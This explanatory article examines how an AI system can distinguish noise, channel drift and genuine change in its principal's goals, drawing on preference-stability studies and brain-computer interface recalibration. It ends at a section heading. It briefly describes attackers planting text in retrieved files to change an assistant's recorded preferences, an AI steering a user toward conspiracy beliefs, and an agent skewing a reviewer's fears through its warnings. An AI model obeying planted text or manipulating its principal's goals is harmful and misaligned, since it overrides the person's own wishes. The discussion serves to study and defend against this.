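# How an AI System Can Tell Noise, Drift and Genuine Change in Human Goals Apart

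## What might have changed when a person's choices change?

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf works from a model of what that person wants. Developers build the model from evidence such as ratings, choices between two answers, written instructions and corrections. The person is called the system's principal, meaning the one whose goals it should serve and whose corrections it should accept. A signal is anything the system observes that bears on those goals. The model needs updating because people change their minds. But their choices can also change because they misclick, get tired or react to how a question looks on a screen. Engineers of brain–computer interfaces, statisticians and AI alignment researchers have each faced the problem of telling a new goal from these other causes.

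Suppose a reviewer at a software company approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes, such as running a command or deleting old records. For months the reviewer approved 90% of proposals, but now approves 60%. The agent learns from these decisions, so its developers have to work out what caused the drop.

### Possible causes

The drop could be luck. If 60% means three approvals out of the last five, a reviewer whose habits have not changed would approve three or fewer about 8% of the time. If it means 300 out of 500, luck almost certainly doesn't explain the drop. For cases in between, statistical tests can calculate how often luck alone would produce a drop at least as large.

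A person's choices may change because the agent is proposing different things. Suppose a reviewer approves every routine action and half of the risky ones. When routine actions make up 80% of proposals, the reviewer approves 90% of all proposals. If the agent moves on to harder work and routine actions fall to 20%, the approval rate drops to 60%, even though the reviewer treats each kind of proposal as before.

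Developers can check for this by comparing decisions on similar proposals, but the mix of proposals can also shift the standard people judge by. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) had volunteers act as a research ethics board. According to Scientific American, the volunteers approved or rejected mock proposals that independent raters had placed on a range from ethical to unethical. When the researchers made unethical proposals rare, volunteers began to object to innocuous ones. So if an agent improves and makes fewer bad proposals, its reviewer could start rejecting proposals that would have passed a year earlier. The effect can also run the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in visual search people usually miss more targets when targets are rare, and feedback on people's answers affects which pattern appears.

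A redesigned interface could produce the whole drop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of prompts asking permission for a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which is an approval rate of 61%. Some of the gap must come from differences in content between plans and single actions. Still, a company that moved its reviewer from single actions to plans could see a fall of this size without anyone's attitude to risk changing.

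In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators judge the same chatbot answers in two formats. Annotators scored each answer from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared answers in pairs, picking the better one or calling them equal. In 58% of 500 cases judged by humans, the preference implied by the scores disagreed with the direct comparison. Format does not explain all of this disagreement, because people also disagree with each other. On the pairwise task alone, a fourth annotator agreed with the verdict of three others only about 63% of the time.

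Fatigue probably makes a reviewer approve more, so growing tiredness is unlikely to explain a fall in approvals from 90% to 60%. The reviewer may instead have been tired at 90% and alert at 60%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" for people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact rates may not carry over, because Anthropic was making the case for replacing such prompts with an automated check and the testers were not working on their own code. Making many decisions may not always cause fatigue, either. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues,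 2025) looked for it in medical judgements at a national telephone advice service and did not find it.

The new choices may come from someone else, such as a colleague covering the shift or an attacker who has slipped text into the conversation. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that has recorded a user's preference for detailed technical explanations and then, in week six, receives a sentence asking for short summaries with no code. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity in team meetings and depth elsewhere, or may be reacting sarcastically to a long answer. Or an attacker may have planted the sentence in a file the assistant retrieved. The evidence within a single turn is the same in all four cases. Checking where the text came from helps only partly, because a user can unknowingly paste a planted passage into the chat.

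The agent may have influenced the reviewer. Agents write the descriptions that reviewers read, and an agent that attaches long warnings to certain actions could make the reviewer more fearful of them, perhaps permanently. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose way of evaluating outcomes changes partly in response to what the AI does. They note that the same mathematics can describe both influence that looks sinister and influence that looks welcome. For the reviewer, an accurate safety briefing would be welcome influence.

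Finally, the reviewer may have changed their mind about risk, say after reading that a single command deleted another firm's production database. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and broad values. A change at one of these levels may leave another intact. The reviewer may care about customers' data as much as before, and tolerate less risk because of that concern. The agent has to respect the reviewer's risk tolerance, so a lasting change in it counts as a change of goal.

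### A simple model of the signal

One line covers all of these causes:

**signal = f(goal, channel) + noise**

The goal is what the reviewer wants, in this case how much risk is acceptable. The channel is everything between that goal and the recorded decision, including which proposals arrive, how the screen presents them, what state the reviewer is in, and who is at the keyboard. The function f maps the goal and the channel to approvals and rejections.

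Noise is variation in the signal, such as a misclick or the effect of one bad night's sleep, that reflects no lasting change. Channel drift is a lasting change in how the goal shows up in the signal while the goal stays the same. For example, a reviewer's permanent move to the night shift causes channel drift if it changes how they click but not what they want. A goal change is a lasting change in what the principal wants. It is an induced change if the AI system or someone else's manipulation causes it. A genuine change is a goal change that counts as the principal's own, by a test that somebody has to state and defend.

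In a numerical example, the proposals' true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the reviewer approves a proposal whenever the risk shown on the screen is below their tolerance.

| Situation | Goal: risk tolerated | Channel: risk the screen adds | Approves when true risk is below | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| Change of mind | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
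| Redesigned screen | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60% |

The reviewer approves and rejects exactly the same proposals in the last two rows, so even a million more decisions would not distinguish them. The decisions depend only on the reviewer's tolerance minus the risk the screen adds. A tolerance of 75 with 15 points added would fit the record equally well, as would a tolerance of 50 with a screen that hides 10 points. The right response still depends on the cause. If the reviewer changed their mind, the agent should stop proposing actions with a risk between 60 and 90. If the redesign caused the change, somebody should fix the screen, because the reviewer would still accept those actions if they could see the risk properly.

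Including randomness in a model of choice does not show whether a person now values the options differently or chooses less consistently. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model of imperfect choice in alignment research, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(*β* × its expected utility). At *β* = 0 people choose at random, and as *β* grows they come closer to always taking the best option. For one kind of proposal, where approving is better than rejecting by an amount *u*, the chance of approval is 1/(1 + exp(−*βu*)). If the approval rate falls from 90% to 60%, *βu* falls from about 2.2 to about 0.4. The reviewer may now see less than a fifth of the old advantage in approving, or may choose with less than a fifth of the old consistency, and the approval rate can't distinguish between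 the two because it determines only the product *βu*.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general result. It models a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour, so that the behaviour is *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because one such planner ignores its input and always produces that behaviour.

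Preferring simple explanations does not rule out such silly planners either. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward function gives a pair that is about as simple as the original and fits the behaviour equally well. The flipped pair describes a reviewer who wants the database deleted but reliably fails to bring that about. The proof already assumes that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so more observation cannot solve the problem. The observer needs an assumption from outside the data about what people want or how they go wrong.

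In everyday cases such assumptions are easy to make. If the old screen is put back for a day and approvals return to 90%, the new screen caused the change, provided the reviewer's tolerance did not happen to move back on the same day. An anchor is the thing assumed to stay fixed, in this case the tolerance.

Some psychologists would object to the model's first term, the goal. Kanwal and Tran draw on decades of research in which people form preferences while answering. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when its description gives survival rates than when it gives mortality rates, although the odds are identical. If preferences work that way, a person may have no finished goal before they choose. A weaker version of the model is still possible, in which the goal is whatever stays the same when the wording and the screen vary. A reviewer's view on deleting customer data is probably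 quite stable in this sense, but their view on the ninth formatting change of the afternoon may not be stable at all.

### What "drift" and "recalibration" mean in different fields

Researchers have used the word "drift" for almost every part of this model. In brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed people control a cursor through electrodes in the brain, the channel drifts. Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, list shifting electrodes, ageing devices and changes in single neurons among the causes. The user still wants the cursor on the target, but the relation between intended movement and recorded activity has changed since the decoder learned it, as *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* explains in more technical terms.

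In machine learning, concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to cover both "virtual" drift, a change in the distribution of inputs, *p*(*X*), and "real" drift, a change in the distribution of outputs given the inputs, *p*(*y*|*X*). In an example from *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025), the drift is real if a reader's interests change while the supply of news stays the same, and virtual if the supply changes while the interests stay the same. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) criticizes loose usage within the field, where people use "concept drift" and "data drift" interchangeably.

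In the reviewer's case, the proposals are inputs and the decisions are outputs. A new mix of proposals is virtual drift. The change of mind and the redesigned screen both alter the decision a given proposal receives, so both are real drift, and even a perfect detector of real drift would flag them in the same way.

In alignment research, "drift" often refers to a change in goals, but whose goals varies between papers. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tests "preference drift" by abruptly redrawing what simulated users want, and confusingly classes this as a modification of the feedback channel, alongside noise. *Technical Report* (2025) and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) use "goal drift" for an AI agent straying from the goal it received. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses "intent drift" for a failure in which instructions the user has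 already replaced still influence the agent's answer. Below, "channel drift" refers to a change in the feedback channel, "goal change" to a change in the person's goals, and "concept drift" to the machine-learning notion.

"Recalibration" here means refitting the mapping from signal to inferred goal so that the two match again, as when engineers refit a decoder to new brain activity. In health research it means a change within the patient. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. The patient's standard for rating pain has changed. In the terms above, that change is channel drift, and recalibration in the first sense would correct for it.

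### Fixed models and the two ways to go wrong

Most AI training avoids the problem by assuming that preferences don't change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, developers collect judgements of sample answers, fit a reward model to those judgements and train the system to score well on it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) write in *Moral Change or Noise?* that the standard way to learn moral preferences is also to ask a single round of questions. Tan and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume stable preferences when a system deals with people only over short periods.

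Assuming that preferences are fixed is also convenient, because it makes "best" well defined. Carroll and colleagues show that when preferences can change, there may be no course of action that is best by both the earlier and the later ones. In their example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the system does best by converting him, because he rates the first push at −100 and every later one at +100. Scoring every step by his initial preferences prevents this, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system then gives him conspiracy material forever.

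A fixed model also becomes outdated. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a person's right answer switches once, at an unknown time and with no other visible sign, a system that never uses feedback after acting makes errors in proportion to the length of the interaction. If the switch is equally likely at any time, even the best such system gets about a quarter of all rounds wrong on average. A system that updates on its first error after each switch makes only about as many mistakes as there are switches. This last result assumes that feedback reveals the right action, and the reviewer's rejections do so only if the channel has not changed.

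The system therefore has to update its model of the principal's goal, and it can make two kinds of error. A false update changes the model when no genuine change has occurred, for instance when the agent learns to be timid because of a badly designed screen. Adopting an induced change that fails the test of genuineness is also a false update. A missed update keeps the old model after a genuine change, as when the agent dismisses a newly cautious reviewer's rejections as noise. The failure that Zhang and colleagues call intent drift is a clear example of a missed update, since the user has said outright what changed. Which error does more damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do in the meantime.

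A system that accepts fewer planted claims tends to reject more genuine revisions, and vice versa. Hossain and colleagues prove this for rules that look only at when a contradicting statement arrives and where it came from. For these rules, the two error rates add up to at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* measures how distinguishable planted claims and genuine revisions remain on those features after an attacker has made them as alike as possible. If *δ* is 0.2, a rule that rejects only 10% of genuine revisions must accept at least 70% of planted claims. A system that reads the whole history of the interaction can do better against an attacker whose methods stay fixed. The bound doesn't apply when the system asks the user, because asking brings in new information. Asking is worthwhile whenever the burden of the question plus the chance of a wrong answer is smaller than the error rate without asking.

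## How much do people's stated preferences shift over days and months?

People often answer the same question differently on different days, even when nothing has happened in between, so a system that treats every different answer as a change of mind will make many false updates. To find out how many, researchers ask people the same questions again after a day, a fortnight or several years. Noise makes answers disagree almost as much after a day as after a month, but lasting changes add up, so answers given years apart agree less than answers given days apart.

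### Choosing who gets a kidney

Keswani and colleagues showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which one should have priority for the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. People could attend up to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions. The results cover only those 404, who may well be more careful than the people who dropped out.

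Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features reshuffled so that people would not recognise them. A person's response stability on one of these comparisons is the percentage of times they picked their more frequent choice, so someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80%. On average, people went against their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

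Those rates are higher than they look. Someone who saw a comparison six times and tossed a coin each time would still make their more common choice about 66% of the time on average, because one patient usually comes out ahead by luck. Guessing would therefore produce a reversal rate of about 34%, and 20% is more than half of that. A system that compares today's answer with yesterday's would also see disagreement more often than the reversal rate, because if someone goes against their usual choice 20% of the time, any two of their answers differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

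Reversals were rarest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. To measure how hard each person found each comparison, Keswani and colleagues used the person's other answers to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. They then added up the weights for each patient and counted a comparison as difficult if the totals were close. People reversed themselves more often on difficult comparisons, and also if they took many features into account.

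Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had found the same pattern in two smaller studies, with 19 and 52 participants and up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger one, people reversed themselves at most 1% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on cases that divided people. Misclicks can't explain much of this, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials. They weren't rushing either, since answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds on one case compared with 9.1 for usual answers.

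A person can reverse a choice without changing their values. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two similar patients may pick a different one each time while following the same rule. Close calls like this best reveal where a person draws the line, so the answers most useful to an AI system are also the noisiest.

### Did the rule change, or only the answers?

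Six repeated cases can't show whether someone's whole way of deciding has changed. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how often the predictions matched. Some matches happen by chance, so they corrected for those:

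**model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.7. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Models from sessions further apart agreed less, as expected if people's rules were changing. But the rank correlation between the time gap and model stability was only −0.12, so the gap accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in ranks. Most of the disagreement was already there after a couple of days. Even people who attended all five sessions completed them in only about eight days, so these data provide little evidence about slower changes.

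Some of the disagreement also comes from the fitting. Sixty answers are too few to determine a person's rule precisely, so the models would differ between sessions even for someone who never changed. To estimate the size of this effect, Boerstler and colleagues made up a fixed rule and applied it with perfect consistency to the cases their participants had seen. Models fitted to different sessions of these artificial answers agreed about 88% of the time, compared with about 80% for the models of real participants. By this measure, the fitting accounts for more than half of the disagreement.

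Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people change their rule between sessions. That doesn't quite follow, because the artificial answers contained no noise. A person with a fixed rule who wavers on close calls would also produce models that agree less than 88% of the time.

The researchers were also surprised that models fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed only about six percentage points more than models of different people did. This comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they are, because the researchers fitted each model in the between-person comparison to all of a person's sessions, which makes it less noisy than a model fitted to a single session.

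### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on both measures, which gives four groups.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features as time went on |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also relied on fewer features, but started with more |
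| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, with weights that kept shifting |

The 153 people who were unstable on both measures seem the most likely to have really changed, though Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that some may simply have answered more randomly. The researchers report that the weights these people gave to the features shifted more and more across sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But the measure of shift adds each session's shift to the previous total, so it can only go up, and random answers would also make the fitted weights shift between sessions.

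Unstable people's answers were harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of their answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When the researchers instead fine-tuned a single language model, GPT-2, on everyone's answers, the difference shrank to 5 points, but only because the model did worse for every group.

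If lasting change caused these errors, a model trained on early answers should get steadily worse at predicting later ones. For the people who were unstable on both measures, it got worse only slowly. A network trained on their first session started with an error rate of about 24%, and a tenfold increase in the number of questions since training added at most about 3 percentage points. Most of the errors were there from the start, which again suggests noise rather than a changing goal.

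### Fatigue or a settled view?

People with stable answers came to rely on fewer features, which was the clearest trend in the data. Keswani and colleagues give two possible reasons. Participants may have grown tired and saved effort by checking only the features they cared about most, in which case an AI system should learn from their earlier choices, when they still considered everything. Or they may have worked out what they thought by making the choices, in which case their later choices are the better guide.

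The first explanation is that the channel changed because participants put in less effort, and the second is that the goal itself took shape during the study. Both predict the same choices, so we can't distinguish them from choices alone.

The timing counts a little against ordinary tiredness as the explanation. Someone who gets tired after 40 comparisons has two days to recover, so tiredness should show up within each session rather than build up across sessions. Boredom with the study could still build up.

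Participants' own accounts don't settle the question either. After the fifth session, the researchers asked people how much each feature had mattered to them. By one of three measures, people with stable answers reported caring about more features than their choices reflected. They may still have cared about those features but stopped checking them, or they may not have known their own habits very well. The researchers asked only once, so we can't tell whether people's stated views had narrowed along with their choices. A long break might help show whether participants were bored or had made up their minds, since only the bored ones should return to their fuller rule. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

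### Preferences before and after a planned event

Kidney allocation is a hypothetical problem for most people, and nothing in the study gave participants a reason to change their minds. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) looked for change around events in people's own lives in *HorizonBench*, to get realistic numbers for a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants notice changed preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart and gave 83,024 ratings on a seven-point scale.

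Each survey covered 52 everyday preferences, such as how much people like spicy food or competitive environments. Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, then chose and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

Complete ratings were available for 470 events that had happened or were under way. After 17.5% of these events (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points, the distance from "strongly dislike" to neutral. This share depends heavily on the cut-off, falling from 69.6% for moves of at least one point to 45.7% for at least two and 6.6% for at least four.

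The 17.5% includes whatever movement would have happened anyway, because Li and colleagues give no comparison with periods in which no event took place. It therefore doesn't show that about one planned event in six changes what people want. Delayed and cancelled events would make a natural control group, since the participants had made similar plans and chosen six preferences in the same way, but Li and colleagues left those events out of the calculation, according to their appendix.

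### How much of that could be noise?

People's answers shift quite a lot even over two weeks. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) includes a retest of 200 people after that interval. They gave the same answer to 80% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, but to only 58% of personality items. In economic games, where people choose how to divide or risk money, they made the same choice 53% of the time. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which covers over 2,000 people, reports a higher figure of about 82%, partly because it gives credit for close answers to numerical questions.

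Suppose each of the six ratings has a 42% chance of changing by at least one point, as the personality items did, and that the ratings change independently. Then two to five of them would change 79% of the time without any event. Li and colleagues found that this happened 69.6% of the time after events. By this rough estimate, small changes after events are no more common than retest noise alone would produce.

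Moves of three points or more are harder to judge. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, a study of a personality questionnaire, cites earlier research in which the typical retest correlation for a single item fell from 0.70 after one day to 0.63 after four weeks, so here too most of the disagreement appeared within a day. Suppose the ratings in the event study have a retest correlation of 0.65 and the noise follows a bell curve. Noise alone would then move the ratings of 3% of events by three points or more if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 19% if the standard deviation is 2, as it would be if all seven answers were equally common.

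Noise could therefore explain between about a sixth and all of the 17.5%. The low end is probably too low, because the calculation treats the ratings as independent, and a good or bad mood can shift several related ratings at once. Anyone with the released data could replace this guesswork by directly comparing the events that happened with the ones that fell through.

The 17.5% comes from one follow-up about two weeks later, so even a real shift might be a temporary effect of a good holiday rather than a lasting change in preference. The participants were also an unusual group. All but one were recorded as aged 18 to 39, and about 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

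Participants also forecast their own future ratings at every survey. Economists have argued that people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will, an error called projection bias. If so, participants should have predicted less change in their ratings than actually occurred. Li and colleagues released the forecasts so that others can test this, but they don't report how accurate the forecasts were.

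*Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) uses an Italian household survey to study the effect of a 2009 earthquake with a proper comparison group. Some people in the affected area had answered that year's survey before the earthquake, and others answered within weeks after it. Those interviewed afterwards reported much less patience, meaning that they gave less weight to future money compared with money now. The drop also appears in a comparison with people from other areas, and patience was still low in 2011 and 2013. This shows that a lasting change can happen quickly, but not that such changes are common, because an earthquake is not a typical life event.

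### Values and risk tolerance over years

Over a few years, most changes in people's survey answers seem to be temporary. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used General Social Survey data from people who answered the same questions three times, about two years apart. If changes last, a person's first and third answers should agree less than answers from consecutive rounds, but if answers only vary temporarily around a fixed view, every pair should agree equally well.

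The fixed view fitted better in 71% of 536 sets of answers, lasting change fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Lasting change was most common for things people do, such as going to church or to a bar. Gun ownership was one of only three items that showed lasting change in every panel, which is reassuring about the method, since a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that we should assume by default that a changed answer won't be permanent.

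That is a sensible starting point for an AI system too, but the method only shows which pattern fits a whole group better, not how many people changed. If a few people in a large sample change their minds permanently, the model that assumes fixed views may still fit better. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that such comparisons have led researchers to ask whether people change when they should ask how much.

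Four years is also a short time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer studies that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and found change mainly among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study. The importance people gave to achievement and conformity stayed stable. So an assistant probably runs a greater risk of missing a genuine change in a young user it serves for a decade than in a middle-aged user it serves for a month.

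Psychologists and economists have often measured people's tolerance for risk, the preference in the earlier example of the reviewer. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 579,114 people from 33 long-running studies. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. It was 0.61 when people described their own willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, so about three quarters of the variation in a typical behavioural measure was noise.

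The correlation between people's earlier and later descriptions of their own attitude to risk also fell substantially as the time between them grew, as we would expect if some people's attitudes really change over the years. The correlation fell less for behavioural tasks, perhaps because they contained so little reliable signal to begin with.

This is a problem for a system that learns by watching people's choices, because a few risky choices are weak evidence of a person's risk tolerance. Asking people may not solve the problem. Bagaïni and colleagues found that self-descriptions and behavioural tasks correlated at only about 0.1 or less, and unreliable measurement explained little of the mismatch, so the two may not measure the same thing. Combining many answers of the same kind does reduce noise. In the two-week retest of 200 people, personality scores built from several items correlated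 at 0.88, even though people gave the same answer to only 58% of individual items.

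## How do brain–computer interfaces recalibrate without asking the user?

Nobody can look up a person's true risk tolerance to check what a system has inferred from their choices. Brain–computer interfaces pose an easier version of this problem. Their signals change within hours, but engineers usually have a good idea of what the user wants for the next second or two, which is to move a cursor to some spot on a screen, so they can work out how the signals have changed and correct for it. By 2015 they could do this while a paralysed person kept typing.

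### From spikes to a moving cursor

The most common implant is the Utah array, a 4-millimetre square with about 100 silicon needles (Muirhead, Layard Horsfall and colleagues, 2024, *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration*). Surgeons insert it into the part of the brain that controls movement, where each electrode picks up electrical spikes from one or a few neurons. Wilson and colleagues' participant T5, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, had two arrays of 96 electrodes each. Software counted the spikes on each electrode every 20 milliseconds, which gave 192 firing rates each time.

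Many of these neurons fire fastest when the person intends to move in one particular direction. The standard model is

**firing rate = baseline + strength × cos(preferred direction − intended direction)**

A decoder turns the firing rates into cursor movement. A linear decoder multiplies each rate by two weights, one for horizontal and one for vertical speed, and adds up the results for each direction to get the cursor's velocity. T5 moved the cursor by trying to move his hand as if holding a joystick, and selected a target by clicking or by keeping the cursor on it.

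To find the weights, engineers need examples of brain activity with a known intention. They show a target on the screen, assume that the user is trying to move straight towards it, and fit the weights that best turn the recorded activity into that direction. When the decoder stops working well, they can repeat the procedure with new targets, which is called supervised recalibration. This works, but the user has to stop what they are doing. In the first human trial of a Utah array, every session began this way, even if the user only wanted to repeat the previous day's task.

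### Two ways for a decoder to become outdated

Suppose a neuron normally fires 20 times a second and speeds up when T5 wants to go right, so the decoder turns any firing above 20 into a push to the right. If the baseline rises to 25, the cursor gets a constant push to the right, even while T5 rests. A change in the neuron's tuning instead alters how his intentions map to movement. For example, if the neuron starts to speed up when he wants to go up, his attempts to go up push the cursor to the right.

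Wilson and colleagues measured both in 73 sessions over five years by fitting a decoder to one session and testing it on another. After one to two weeks, the constant push was typically 79% as strong as the push T5 produced at full effort, which makes control almost impossible.

To measure tuning changes, they treated each decoder's weights as an arrow in a many-dimensional space and calculated the angle between arrows. Identical decoders are 0° apart and unrelated ones 90°. Decoders from the same session typically differed by 41°, and decoders from sessions one to two weeks apart by 71°. Some of the 41° is probably fitting error, just as models fitted to the same person's kidney choices disagree even if the person's rule is fixed. If all 41° were fitting error, the real change over one to two weeks would be about 64°.

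Over a single session, baseline shifts seem to do more damage than changes in tuning. Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues (2015), in *Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface*, switched off all automatic corrections while a man with the motor neurone disease ALS was typing, and he soon lost the ability to type. Turning the baseline corrections back on restored it. A decoder from about an hour earlier then worked at least as well as a freshly fitted one, so a change in tuning was probably not the main problem. Baseline shifts have no fixed limit, but the researchers point out that a preferred direction can be wrong by 180° at most, and that users can partly compensate by aiming differently.

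### Subtracting the average

The simplest automatic method is to keep measuring each electrode's average firing rate and subtract it. Wilson and colleagues had T5 relax for 30 seconds each day, then adjusted the decoder so that its average output over those 30 seconds was zero. This adjustment relies on the assumption that a relaxed person wants the cursor to stay still.

Correcting baseline shifts with a running average of neural firing is harder while someone is using the cursor. If the average updates quickly and the user moves right for a while, the extra firing becomes part of the average. The software then subtracts some of the user's intended movement, and the cursor tends to slide left afterwards. If the average updates slowly, a real baseline shift goes uncorrected for too long. Meanwhile, the user's effort to counter the unwanted movement also distorts the new average. Jarosiewicz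 and colleagues conclude that the bias would effectively never disappear.

They therefore estimated the bias from the cursor's movement. Their software kept a running average of the decoded velocities, counting only those above a speed threshold, and subtracted it from the cursor's velocity. The threshold excludes the slow movements a user makes while struggling against a bias. This method can't repair a tuning change, but it can correct a bias if the user's fast movements go about equally often in every direction, because anything left in the average must then come from the channel.

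### Aligning new signals with old ones

Distribution alignment is meant to correct for tuning changes without any information about targets. It depends on neurons firing in coordinated patterns that persist even when individual electrodes pick up different neurons. If software can transform today's activity so that its overall distribution matches that of a reference day, the old decoder should work again.

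Factor-analysis stabilization first summarises the activity on all electrodes as a few underlying patterns (six for T5). It then finds the electrodes whose contributions to these patterns have changed least, and uses them to calculate the rotation that best aligns the new patterns with the old ones. Finally, it applies this rotation to all the new data and passes the result to the old decoder. A newer method, the adversarial domain adaptation network (ADAN), replaces the rotation with a neural network, so it can also correct more complicated distortions.

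Both methods assume that activity with the same distribution has the same meaning, which can be false. If T5 moves equally often in all directions, his activity may form a roughly circular cloud, and a circle looks the same after any rotation. Only the stable electrodes then show the cloud's correct orientation, and fewer of them remain over time. *Association profile conditioning in a set-temporal transformer for cross-session intracortical motor decoding* (2026) makes a similar point about single neurons, which may keep their firing statistics while their link to behaviour changes. More unlabelled data would not reveal such a change.

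Alignment had worked in monkeys, but human signals may be less stable. Jarosiewicz and colleagues mention that human implants have 13 centimetres of wire that can pick up electrical noise, compared with 3 centimetres in monkeys, and that the human brain moves more inside the skull.

### Inferring the target

Someone who selects the letter R on a virtual keyboard was presumably aiming for R just before. Jarosiewicz and colleagues based retrospective target inference (RTI) on this idea. After each selection, their software labels the user's intention at each moment of the previous five seconds as "towards the selected key". It leaves out moments when the cursor was moving away from that key or was already very close to it. It then refits the decoder as in supervised recalibration, but uses these inferred labels, called pseudo-labels, in place of known targets.

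In 19 sessions, four participants typed an average of 12.0 correct characters a minute with RTI decoders and 11.4 with standard ones, a difference well within the margin of error. One participant then typed in six sessions over 42 days with the baseline corrections and no further calibration task. *Retrospectively supervised click decoder calibration for self-calibrating point-and-click brain–computer interfaces* reports a similar result for another participant over 29 days, using software that also recalibrated click detection.

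RTI learns nothing while the user isn't selecting anything, such as when they hover over a menu. Wilson and colleagues developed PRI-T (probabilistic retrospective inference of targets) to use the cursor's whole path. It infers the target with a hidden Markov model, a standard way to estimate something unseen that changes over time from noisy observations.

1. The software divides the screen into a grid of 20 by 20 squares, any of which could be the target. It assumes that the target stays the same from one 20-millisecond step to the next with probability 0.999, and otherwise jumps to a random square.
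2. It assumes that the cursor heads roughly towards the target, but less reliably when it is close, because a small change in position then changes the angle a lot.
3. From the recorded path, it calculates the most probable sequence of targets. It also calculates how confident it can be at each moment, as the probability of the likeliest square.
4. It refits the decoder to these pseudo-labels and weights each moment by the square of the confidence, so a moment with 90% confidence counts nine times as much as one with 30%.

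The confidence weights improved results for T5 but worsened them for a second participant, T11, so they may need testing for each user. Both RTI and PRI-T rely on the assumed structure of the task, in which the user heads for one target after another. They would treat any departure from that pattern as a change in the channel.

### Sixty simulated days

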